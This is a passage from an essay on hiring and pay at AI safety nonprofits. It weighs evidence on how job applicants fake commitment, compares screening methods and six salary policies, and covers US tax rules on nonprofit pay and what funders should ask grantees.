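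Managers who had been generous themselves cared more about generosity in workers. The third who had shared the most valued an extra shared token 76 per cent more than other managers did, and almost as much as an extra correct answer. Managers also disagreed sharply about able but selfish workers. One worker had solved every problem but shared nothing. Of the 78 managers, 21 ranked this worker in their top three and 22 in their bottom five.

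The workers chose how much to share before they knew anyone would judge them on it, so they had no reason to pretend. The experiment therefore shows how students weigh ability against generosity when they can trust what they see, but not whether they could tell when someone was faking generosity. The stakes were a few dollars, the work was adding numbers, and 20 workers are too few to show whether the managers were right to favour ability. Still, the results suggest that technical staff may undervalue commitment even when they can see it, and that the choice of interviewer matters. The selection panels in Zambia also gave more weight to exam results than to prosociality.

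### How easily can applicants fake it?

In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) interviewed 111 psychology students in Germany twice, with the same 20 questions. In one interview, students gave honest answers to a master's student in a departmental kitchen. In the other, they dressed up and tried to impress a faculty member, as if applying for an attractive master's programme, and the top 5 per cent won €50. Trying to impress raised the average score from 3.20 to 3.62 out of 5, or about one and a half standard deviations.

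Trying to impress also made the interview a worse guide to students' helpfulness and a better guide to their academic ability. Honest answers had a correlation of 0.51 with how much students said they helped out at the university, for example by encouraging classmates who felt low, and 0.15 with their grades. When students were trying to impress, those correlations were 0.13 and 0.34.

Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the students rated their own helpfulness, and two honest accounts by the same person tend to agree. The two settings also used different interviewers. But the result is still worrying for a safety organisation, because students with higher scores on a cognitive test improved slightly more when they tried to impress. The pretenders who are hardest to catch may therefore have the ability an employer most wants.

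Experience doesn't seem to help interviewers much. *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* describes five experiments in which 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices often failed to detect impression management. However, *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* reports that although less honest people admitted to more faking, people who admitted to more faking were no more successful in real interviews. This is only mildly reassuring, since weaker candidates may fake more and might have done worse without it.

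Questionnaires are even easier to fake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies and found that job applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a review of 20 studies that tested the same people twice and found that they scored moderately higher when the result mattered, so the gap probably isn't only due to conscientious people applying for more jobs.

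The questionnaires do reflect real differences in motivation when respondents have no reason to exaggerate. Tepe and Vanhuysse found in *Are future bureaucrats more prosocial?* that German students with higher public service motivation scores behaved more altruistically in games played for real money. Employers can't recreate those conditions, because applicants want the job and so have a reason to exaggerate.

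The type of question may affect how much applicants fake. Buehl and colleagues cite survey evidence that people fake more when asked what they would do in an imaginary situation. People also fake more under follow-up questioning, which is how most interviewers would test a suspicious answer. According to a University of Calgary news article (2018), longer interviews with specific questions about past behaviour encourage honesty, and reference checks often expose people who made things up. So "Tell me about a project you dropped because it wasn't going to help" is probably a better question than "What would you work on here?"

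Employers are better at predicting performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare hiring methods by how closely their scores correlate with later job performance:

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

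In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. These scores have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, so they account for only about 18 per cent of the differences in performance, and results vary a good deal between employers. None of these figures measures commitment. The German students also had a structured interview, and their scores lost most of their correlation with helpfulness once the students wanted to impress.

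### What safety organisations do

The training organisation BlueDot Impact spoke to hiring managers at more than ten safety organisations for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. It reports that they want people who can explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who have ideally made career choices that reflect it. BlueDot also says that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation. However, it has an obvious interest in saying so, and 30 hours is little time to spend for anyone who wants a job paying $300,000.

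Most organisations seem to rely on conversation. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* lists "mission alignment" as a topic for both the half-hour screening call and the final hour with the leadership. METR uses behavioural interviews alongside its work tests and trial. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind* encourages applicants to write a paragraph on why they want to join, and warns that mission alignment is especially hard to judge from a CV alone.

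Applicants can rehearse for interviews. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, a public guide, lists questions such as which alignment problems are most neglected. Applicants can also have a chatbot draft the paragraph on motivation in their written application. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* found that applicants who used more AI-written text did somewhat worse, but did not establish whether reviewers were penalising the text or the applications were weaker anyway.

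MATS has the most detailed figures on screening for motivation. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. The application form asked them to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the top-scoring fifth of applicants and 3.8 per cent of the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, had almost no power to predict shortlisting.

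A fourfold difference from one quick question is useful to a programme with so many applicants. But the score predicts which applicants mentors wanted, and that depends on skill as well as commitment. A high score may mean only that the applicant has read the same essays as the person who wrote the reference ranking.

Mentors' later ratings would be a better test, since they include mission alignment. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in overall ratings in three earlier cohorts, among the 55 to 67 fellows in each with complete data. These ratings also cover skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four parts are so closely correlated that they mostly measure a single general impression.

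Even after working with a fellow for weeks, mentors give ratings that barely separate commitment from skill. They may assume that a fellow who does good research must care about the mission, or caring may make people do better research. An interviewer who has only an hour with an applicant will probably not separate the two any better.

### Comparing the screens

A screen works best when passing it is a much greater burden for someone pretending to be committed than for someone who is. The practical options compare roughly as follows.

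| Screen | Cost to a committed applicant | Cost to a pretender | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Minutes | Minutes | Candid or modest people |
| Past volunteering or unpaid work | Free time or lost pay, partly repaid by enjoying it | The same time or pay, with less enjoyment | Parents, carers and people who need the money |
| References | Very little | High, if past colleagues know better | Newcomers with no contacts in the field |
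| Work trial | A few days | A few days | People who can't take leave |
| Discussion of research priorities | Little, if they already think about them | Days or weeks of study | Newcomers, and people with unusual views |
| Donation pledge | Money they may want to give anyway | Little, if they can stop later | People with debts or dependants |
| Pay cut | Lost salary, less what the mission is worth to them | All of the lost salary | People with dependants |

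Past work in the field is stronger evidence of commitment when the applicant gave up more to do it. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that MATS pays its fellows $1,250 a week, which comes to $15,000 for the 12-week programme. An engineer on $400,000 a year would lose about $92,000 in salary over that time, so taking part would cost her about $77,000, while it might cost a student nothing. Larkin also notes that the programme often leads to jobs at the labs, so a careerist has good reason to apply. An employer would learn more by asking what someone turned down to take part than by counting the programmes on a CV.

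A work trial tests skill well but reveals little about motivation, because a careerist will also work hard for two days while people are watching. An employer learns more if the task involves a choice. For example, the employer could give the applicant a result that looks impressive but fails a careful check. An applicant who reports the flaw has at least shown the right habit, though she may have guessed that it was a test.

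Referees have seen how a person behaves when no job is at stake. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* rates references and the work test as the most informative parts of its hiring for judging research ability, and says the interviews mostly checked fit. MATS (2026) found that having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than having any other type of referee, but did little to help predict mentors' later ratings once other information was taken into account. In a field this small, such a reference may partly show whom an applicant knows.

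Discussing research priorities with applicants is worthwhile even when it fails to reveal their motives. Someone who fakes commitment but spends three weeks learning which problems matter, and why, is a more useful employee than a faker who hasn't. The discussion also identifies applicants who are sincerely committed but misunderstand the organisation's aims, which no test of generosity would do.

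Applicants can use money to show commitment, by pledging to donate part of their salary or by accepting a pay cut. Giving away 10 per cent of a $400,000 salary costs $40,000 a year, but a pretender can pledge this at the interview and break the pledge once she has the job. Records of past donations are harder to fake. A pay cut is harder still, though a pretender without a better offer loses nothing by accepting one, and accepting less may show generosity without showing shared values. Demanding a pay cut also defeats the purpose of screening, which is to let the employer pay well.

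Combining imperfect screens can work well. Suppose the nonprofit with 45 applicants uses two screens, each of which passes 90 per cent of committed people and 50 per cent of the rest. If the screens fail independently, about 24 committed and 4 uncommitted applicants pass both, and the committed share is 87 per cent. References and a discussion of priorities might be close to independent, because a persuasive applicant can't easily change what a former manager remembers. A questionnaire and an interview about motives would not be, since someone who can fake one can probably fake the other.

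Every added step also takes time from people who won't get the job. *Applying to MATS* says the first form takes one to two hours, so 2,200 applicants would spend 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it before any tests or interviews.

### Commitment after hiring

An applicant can be sincere at the interview and lose interest later. A researcher who joins at 25 because she fears a catastrophe may decide at 30 that the danger is smaller than she thought, or find that she needs a bigger salary. Someone who came for the pay may also start to care about the mission after a few years among colleagues who do.

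The closest evidence on whether interviewers can predict lasting commitment comes from a student effective altruism group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that applicants' scores didn't predict how engaged they were with the group afterwards. The group interviewed only 22 to 40 people in each round and in some rounds admitted fewer than half of them, so those comparisons were among people who had all scored fairly well. Fellows who drifted away may also have found useful work elsewhere. The evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that employers can spot lasting commitment in an interview.

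### The cost of selecting for agreement

Commitment is hard to observe, so employers are tempted to test for agreement instead. On MATS's ranking question, for example, an applicant who has thought about AI risk for years and concluded that the reference ranking is wrong gets a low score, and so does one who has never thought about it. Someone who is feigning commitment but has looked up the usual answer scores higher than both.

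Leal's generous managers favoured generous workers, and interviewers may similarly favour people who share their opinions. He warns that this preference can do harm in work that benefits from a variety of people, such as strategic planning. Suppose three researchers review a plan with a serious flaw, and each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing it. If they think independently, the chance that at least one notices is 78 per cent. If they share the same assumptions and so notice the same things, it is still 40 per cent.

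An employer can make careerists easier to identify by asking applicants to criticise its research plans and scoring the quality of their arguments. Someone who cares whether the work succeeds should have some objections, while a careerist may think it safer to agree. This method will become less effective as applicants learn that employers like criticism, though the objections they rehearse can still be good.

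## What pay policy should safety funders and organisations adopt?

The best evidence on how applicants respond to pay comes from field experiments in which employers were hiring village health workers and community agents. But AI safety organisations recruit in a very different market.

### What carries over from the experiments

A safety nonprofit that pays $200,000 competes with labs where most researchers earn about $1 million, on Epoch AI's ballpark figure. A 10 per cent raise would close only $20,000 of that $800,000 gap. Closing all of it would mean paying five times as much, and the Mexican elasticity of 2.15 is no guide to so large a change because it was estimated from two wages, one a third higher than the other. Applied mechanically, it implies that the nonprofit could employ 32 times as many people (5^2.15 ≈ 32), so an organisation of 20 would grow to more than 600.

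Much of the pay gap between AI companies and nonprofits consists of shares. OpenAI has advertised for an alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, at $295,000 to $500,000 plus shares. Anthropic has offered $315,000 to $340,000 plus shares for a research post. A nonprofit can match those salaries but not the shares, so raising its base pay will do more to attract people who need a good income now than people who hope to become rich.

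Applicants in Mexico and Zambia varied widely in ability, and recruiters could identify many of the stronger ones from a simple test or exam result. Safety nonprofits choose among people who have mostly done well in demanding degrees or jobs. The remaining differences between these applicants, such as their judgement about which problem deserves two years of work, may matter a great deal but are hard to test. Higher pay might attract a few exceptional researchers, but the nonprofit benefits only if it recognises them.

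The Ugandan result, in which high advertised earnings put off past volunteers, is a bigger concern for a new nonprofit than for one whose work applicants already know. A new employer can reduce the risk by describing the job in detail alongside the salary.

Research is also harder to judge than household visits or vaccinations. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found that its own employees are difficult to evaluate and that being too optimistic about a hire can be harmful, though less so for well-defined work. A safety nonprofit that hired less committed people would probably take longer to notice than the Zambian health ministry would have.

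The biggest difference may be what people would do if the nonprofit didn't hire them. An able Mexican who turned down the government job did the villages no harm by working somewhere else. Suppose a safety researcher's work at a nonprofit would be worth $500,000 a year to the field. If she would otherwise help a lab build more capable models, doing $200,000 of harm, then hiring her is worth $700,000. If she would otherwise do safety research at the lab worth $400,000, hiring her is worth only $100,000. The lab may hire someone else in her place, which would make either adjustment smaller. Still, two directors who agree about how applicants respond to pay could set very different salaries because they disagree about how much good or harm researchers would do at the labs.

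### What a general raise costs per hire

Suppose a nonprofit has 20 staff on $200,000 each and raises everyone's pay by 10 per cent. At an elasticity of 2.15, it could employ 21.5 per cent more people, or 4.3. The new staff's salaries would cost $946,000 a year, and the raises for existing staff would cost another $400,000. The total is about $1.35 million a year, or $313,000 for each new person, although each earns $220,000.

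The elasticity in this sum comes from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Mexican community agents, and is only an illustration. Lower values change the answer a great deal:

| Elasticity | Extra staff | Extra cost per year | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.3 | $1.35 million | $313,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $620,000 | $620,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $444,000 | $2.22 million |

A short formula gives the last column:

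cost per extra person = new salary + old salary / elasticity.

The second term is each new person's share of the raises for existing staff. A raise of g (as a fraction) for N people on a salary of w costs gNw and brings in g × elasticity × N people, so each new person's share is w / elasticity, whatever the values of g and N. A smaller raise therefore brings in fewer people but hardly reduces the cost per person.

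A nonprofit can save money by raising pay only in the roles it needs to fill. Suppose 5 of its 20 staff are engineers, and it needs to hire only engineers. At the Mexican elasticity, a general raise that let it hire about one more engineer would cost roughly $592,000 a year, because the 15 people whose jobs are easy to fill would also get raises. Raising only the engineers' pay would cost $313,000.

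Raising one person's pay tends to raise other people's too. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* and the discussion below it, the author describes two nonprofits that each wanted to hire someone from a better-paying organisation. Neither thought it could match the person's current salary, because the recruit would then have earned more than their supervisor and many other salaries would have had to rise. The next-best candidates were nearly as good, so the nonprofits didn't think the total cost was worthwhile.

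These calculations leave out retention, which may be a better reason to raise pay than attracting applicants. Keeping a researcher who would have left is worth at least as much as hiring a similar one, and nobody has to train her. New staff also take up managers' time. GiveWell says that adding staff often lowers its capacity in the short term, so an organisation whose senior staff are already overstretched may gain little from extra applicants.

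### Six ways to set pay

A hypothetical nonprofit employs a senior engineer who could earn $500,000 elsewhere, a researcher with two children who could earn $250,000, and an operations manager who could earn $120,000. The table shows each person's pay under six policies, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Policy | Engineer | Researcher | Operations manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the market | 500 | 250 | 120 | 870 |
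| Pay 30 per cent below the market | 350 | 175 | 84 | 609 |
| Pay by need (150, plus 30 per child) | 150 | 210 | 150 | 510 |
| Pay everyone 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Pay everyone 150, except the engineer | 400 | 150 | 150 | 700 |
| Match the market, with each person choosing to give back 10 per cent | 450 | 225 | 108 | 783 |

#### Matching the market

METR aims for base salaries competitive with top AI labs. Redwood Research is a small nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. It offers researchers $350,000 to $850,000, according to *Redwood Research*, a page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. The top of that range is well above the OpenAI and Anthropic base salaries quoted above.

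Committed people with families or mortgages gain most from this policy. The employer can no longer use low pay to screen for motivation, and may also lose committed applicants who assume the job will be easy to fill. Market pay also brings the market's pay gaps into the organisation. The engineer in the table earns four times as much as the operations manager, even if losing either would hurt the nonprofit equally.

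An organisation that matches market pay must also choose which market to match. During an earlier hiring round, an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained that it aimed for the 75th percentile of pay at large foundations. It compared itself with foundations, universities and well-paying nonprofits, but not with finance or technology companies. It did not want pay to be the main reason people worked there or left. This is a sensible test for a safety nonprofit too, although it implies a much higher salary for an engineer with a lab offer than for a policy analyst.

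#### A fixed discount

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said it pays people about 70 per cent of what they could confidently expect to earn in industry. It added that it hadn't raised salaries for quite a while and had been drifting below that level. When industry pay rises and an organisation's salaries don't, the discount grows without anyone deciding to increase it. Someone earning $210,000 who could have earned $300,000 in industry is taking a 30 per cent cut. If industry pay for her work rises to $400,000 and her salary stays the same, the cut becomes 47.5 per cent.

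The policy favours people who value the mission highly or have few expenses. People with the best-paid alternatives give up the most money, so the employer is most likely to lose them. In the table, the engineer gives up $150,000 and the operations manager $36,000.

An organisation that bases salaries on what each person could earn elsewhere has to estimate that amount. When Lightcone announced such a policy in 2021, a commenter worried that applicants would have to interview at companies they didn't want to join just to prove their market value. Lightcone replied that it might negotiate or ask a third party for an estimate. Either way, two people doing the same job can be paid differently because one has a better offer from a technology company, which may seem unfair to the other.

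Lightcone's low pay may also reflect a shortage of money. Lightcone said in its appeal it had less than a month of spending in the bank and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. An employer in that position can't treat its salaries purely as a test of commitment.

#### Pay by need

Under this policy, the researcher in the table gets more than the engineer because she has children. It's the cheapest of the six policies, and it helps committed parents who would otherwise have to turn the job down. But the engineer would give up $350,000 a year and probably leave. A childless colleague might also object to earning $60,000 less than the researcher for the same work. One of Ozden's critics pointed out that setting salaries by family circumstances may also be illegal.

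Benefits can also direct some compensation to the people who need it. At METR, everyone is eligible for 21 weeks of parental leave, fertility benefits and help with relocation, but the people who need these benefits get most of the value. Few colleagues will resent a parent for taking leave.

#### One scale for everyone

Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective causes, comes close to this. Its *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* describes a formula that adds £500 to an employee's annual pay for each year of relevant earlier experience and £1,000 for each year at the charity, up to a maximum of £10,000. Someone with four relevant years before joining and five since would get £7,000 extra. The charity recalculates pay every year, so staff don't have to negotiate for raises.

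A formula like this helps people who negotiate badly or whose skills the market undervalues, but the charity will lose specialists who have much better offers. Giving What We Can's salaries are usually higher than those at most nonprofits and lower than those for similar jobs at companies. It makes an exception for specialists by paying a "competitive skills bonus" in a few roles, such as software engineering. This suggests that even an organisation committed to one formula finds it hard to keep a single pay scale when it needs engineers.

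#### High pay for a few scarce roles

The UK AI Security Institute has to work within civil service pay, which is far lower than pay at the labs, so it adds a technical allowance to its researchers' base pay. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical specialists, lists five levels from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The Institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base pay to a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

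Even £145,000 is much less than a lab would offer. The advertisement also promises the kind of benefits Handy and Katz recommended: early access to new models, direct influence on government and freedom to do research without pressure to build products.

American nonprofits also vary pay between roles. METR advertises $153,000 to $215,000 for an IT systems engineer and $492,000 to $578,000 for its head of information security, according to the job site 4 Day Week. Redwood's pay range for researchers starts $100,000 above the top of the range for the person who runs its staffing.

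Paying more for scarce roles keeps specialists without raising everyone's pay, but colleagues may feel that the organisation values them less. An employer can also misjudge which roles are scarce. Some safety recruiters find operations and management posts harder to fill than research posts, so an organisation that pays researchers extra because labs do could be overpaying for the easier job to fill. A better guide than lab salaries is how many acceptable candidates apply for each vacancy and how many of them decline because of the pay.

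#### Market pay with voluntary giving

In the discussion of *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that a number of staff there and at GiveWell donate part of their pay. He had given away or passed up a little over half of his own income that year. When staff can donate what they don't need, the same salary can suit both a parent who needs the money and a single person who doesn't. Donating also lets staff choose which charity gets the money, whereas any salary they waive stays with the employer.

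In a reply to a comment on *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, its author argued that employees' donations can't justify paying more than similar nonprofits, because an employer could pay less and donate the difference. This is partly right, since if someone gives away 30 per cent of a $100,000 raise, the other $70,000 is still a cost. But if the employer needs the higher salary to hire some people, donations from staff who would have come for less recover part of what it pays them.

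Managers shouldn't know which staff donate. If managers know, donations can start to affect promotions, and staff will face an unofficial pay cut that is hardest on people with children.

### What US law allows

American charities can pay high salaries if they can show that the pay is reasonable, meaning that similar organisations would ordinarily pay as much for similar work in similar circumstances. If a charity pays more than that to someone with substantial influence over it, such as its chief executive or a board member, that person owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and a further 200 per cent if they don't repay the excess in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe tax too. These taxes usually don't apply to ordinary researchers, but a charity that overpays its staff in general could still lose its tax exemption.

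A board can protect itself if members with no personal interest in the pay approve it in advance, base it on data for comparable jobs, and record their reasons at the time. The burden then falls on the tax authority to show that the pay was unreasonable. The comparable jobs can include those at companies, so a safety nonprofit may cite a lab's pay for the same kind of work.

GiveWell's *Executive Compensation Review* shows how one board gathered such data. The board compared its executives' pay with that at foundations granting $50 million to $149.9 million a year, because GiveWell had directed $140.9 million to charities in 2018. It also looked at larger foundations and other relevant nonprofits.

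A nonprofit must pay a separate 21 per cent tax on any pay above $1 million a year. Arnold & Porter's *IRS Announces Interpretation of the Expanded Group of Nonprofit Employees* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the tax used to apply mainly to an organisation's five best-paid employees and anyone previously in that group. A 2025 law extended it to all employees. *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026), from the US tax authority, the IRS, confirms that the change applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. The IRS also plans exceptions for some people who do only limited work for the nonprofit.

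The tax applies only to the amount above $1 million. A nonprofit that paid a researcher $1.5 million would owe 21 per cent of $500,000, or $105,000. The METR and Redwood salaries listed above are all below $1 million, so the tax matters only to a nonprofit that tries to match a lab's shares with cash. Before 2026, a large nonprofit could have paid its sixth-highest-paid researcher $1.5 million without owing the tax.

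### What funders should look for

A director usually cares whether a raise will fill her vacancies, but her funder also has to consider where the new people will come from. Suppose that in the example with 20 staff, three of the 4.3 new people come from other nonprofits that the same funder supports, and those nonprofits don't replace them. The field then gains only 1.3 people. The funder saves three salaries of $200,000, so its net cost is about $750,000 a year, or $574,000 for each person new to the field. The cost rises further if the other nonprofits raise their own pay to keep their remaining staff.

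Labour supply is less elastic for the whole field than for one employer, because a single nonprofit can recruit from others in the field, while the field can grow only by attracting people from outside or training new ones.

Moving people within the field can still be worthwhile if they do more good in the new job. Resolution's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* says that the organisation's founders in 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another safety research group. It doesn't indicate that they moved for pay. A funder would need to judge whether they could achieve more together than in their old jobs, which it couldn't learn by counting who moved.

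Funders also compete with nonprofits for staff. A former chief economist of IDinsight, a nonprofit that advises on development programmes, said in the same Forum discussion that talented people had steadily left organisations he knew to work for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. He thought this was because funders could afford to pay more, and because nonprofits feared that donors would see high salaries in their public tax filings. A GiveWell employee said that its written policy is to compare pay with similar organisations, but not to consider how pay affects where talented people work.

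There is a good case for paying grantmakers well at the moment. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Split among 60 grantmakers, that sum alone would be nearly $17 million each, so one more good grantmaker could be worth more than one more good researcher. But people at funders have an interest in believing this, and a nonprofit that loses its research lead to its own funder will find it hard to complain.

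High pay can also keep people at a funder even when they could do more good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving now offers a modest severance payment to staff who leave voluntarily, and the grantmaker in the Forum discussion said that several colleagues had since taken lower-paid jobs at nonprofits. Other well-paying organisations could copy this policy, which has much smaller downsides than a general pay cut.

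#### Should grants cap salaries?

A cap would limit bidding between nonprofits, and some differences in their pay seem unrelated to the labs. Redwood's range for an IT systems administrator is $250,000 to $300,000, while METR's maximum for an IT systems engineer is $215,000, though the jobs may differ more than their titles do.

A salary limit of $300,000 would rule out every researcher salary that Redwood advertises, so people would go to labs instead. It would also be unfair to small nonprofits that depend on one funder, because a well-connected rival could ask another donor to pay the amount above the limit.

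When a grantee wants to raise salaries substantially, funders should ask for evidence, such as how many suitable candidates turned it down in the past year, what those candidates chose instead, and where its recent hires worked before. If most of the candidates chose a lab, higher pay may bring in people the field would otherwise lose. If most went to other safety nonprofits, the funder should usually refuse. The essay suggests that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving do something similar for their own staff, and the data would cost very little to collect.

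#### Money from lab shareholders

Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely, they may have far more to donate. Lightcone guessed in December 2025 that they might be trying to donate more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion a year by the end of 2027, with only about half of it actually reaching charities. That was a forecast, and much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Still, even a small share of it would be large beside what the field now spends. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money by years. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

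When money grows faster than the number of people who can do the work, much of it goes into higher pay. Suppose the field employs 1,000 people on $200,000 each, and donors increase the salary budget by half, from $200 million to $300 million. If the elasticity of labour supply for the whole field is 0.2, salaries will rise by about 40 per cent and the number of staff by only 7 per cent. If it is 2.15, salaries will rise by 14 per cent and staff by 32 per cent. If the elasticity is near 0.2, new donors should put more of their money into training, computing power and management, and less into competing for people already in the field.

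This money also ties nonprofits to the labs' share prices. When Anthropic's shares rise, its staff have more to donate and its job offers become harder to match. If the shares fall, donations may shrink while the nonprofit still has to pay the salaries it promised. A nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models would also face the conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing such donations. Funders can help by making multi-year grants. GiveWell says a clear view of its long-term finances matters more for hiring than cash in the bank. Funders can also give evaluators money that doesn't come from lab shareholders.

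### When each policy is the better choice

For most safety nonprofits, a published scale with higher pay for scarce roles seems the best starting point. It costs much less than raising everyone's pay, and the scale limits how far one outside offer can push up other salaries. The other policies suit employers in particular situations:

| Policy | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| Match the market | Good candidates often decline because of pay, the employer screens well, and it has secure funding for several years |
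| Fixed discount | Plenty of able people apply at the lower salary, and the employer can't easily judge their motivation |
| Pay by need, mainly through benefits | The people it loses are mostly parents or can't afford to live near the office |
| One scale for everyone | Staff could earn similar amounts elsewhere, or close teamwork matters more than hiring a few specialists |
| High pay for scarce roles | Only a few kinds of job are hard to fill, and the employer can show its staff why |
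| Market pay with voluntary giving | Staff differ greatly in wealth and family costs, and can give privately |

A nonprofit's situation may fit more than one row. For example, it may need an engineer with scarce skills but have funding for only 18 months. It could then guarantee her the higher salary for those 18 months and tell her before she accepts that the pay may fall afterwards. That would put off some candidates, but anyone who accepted would know the terms.
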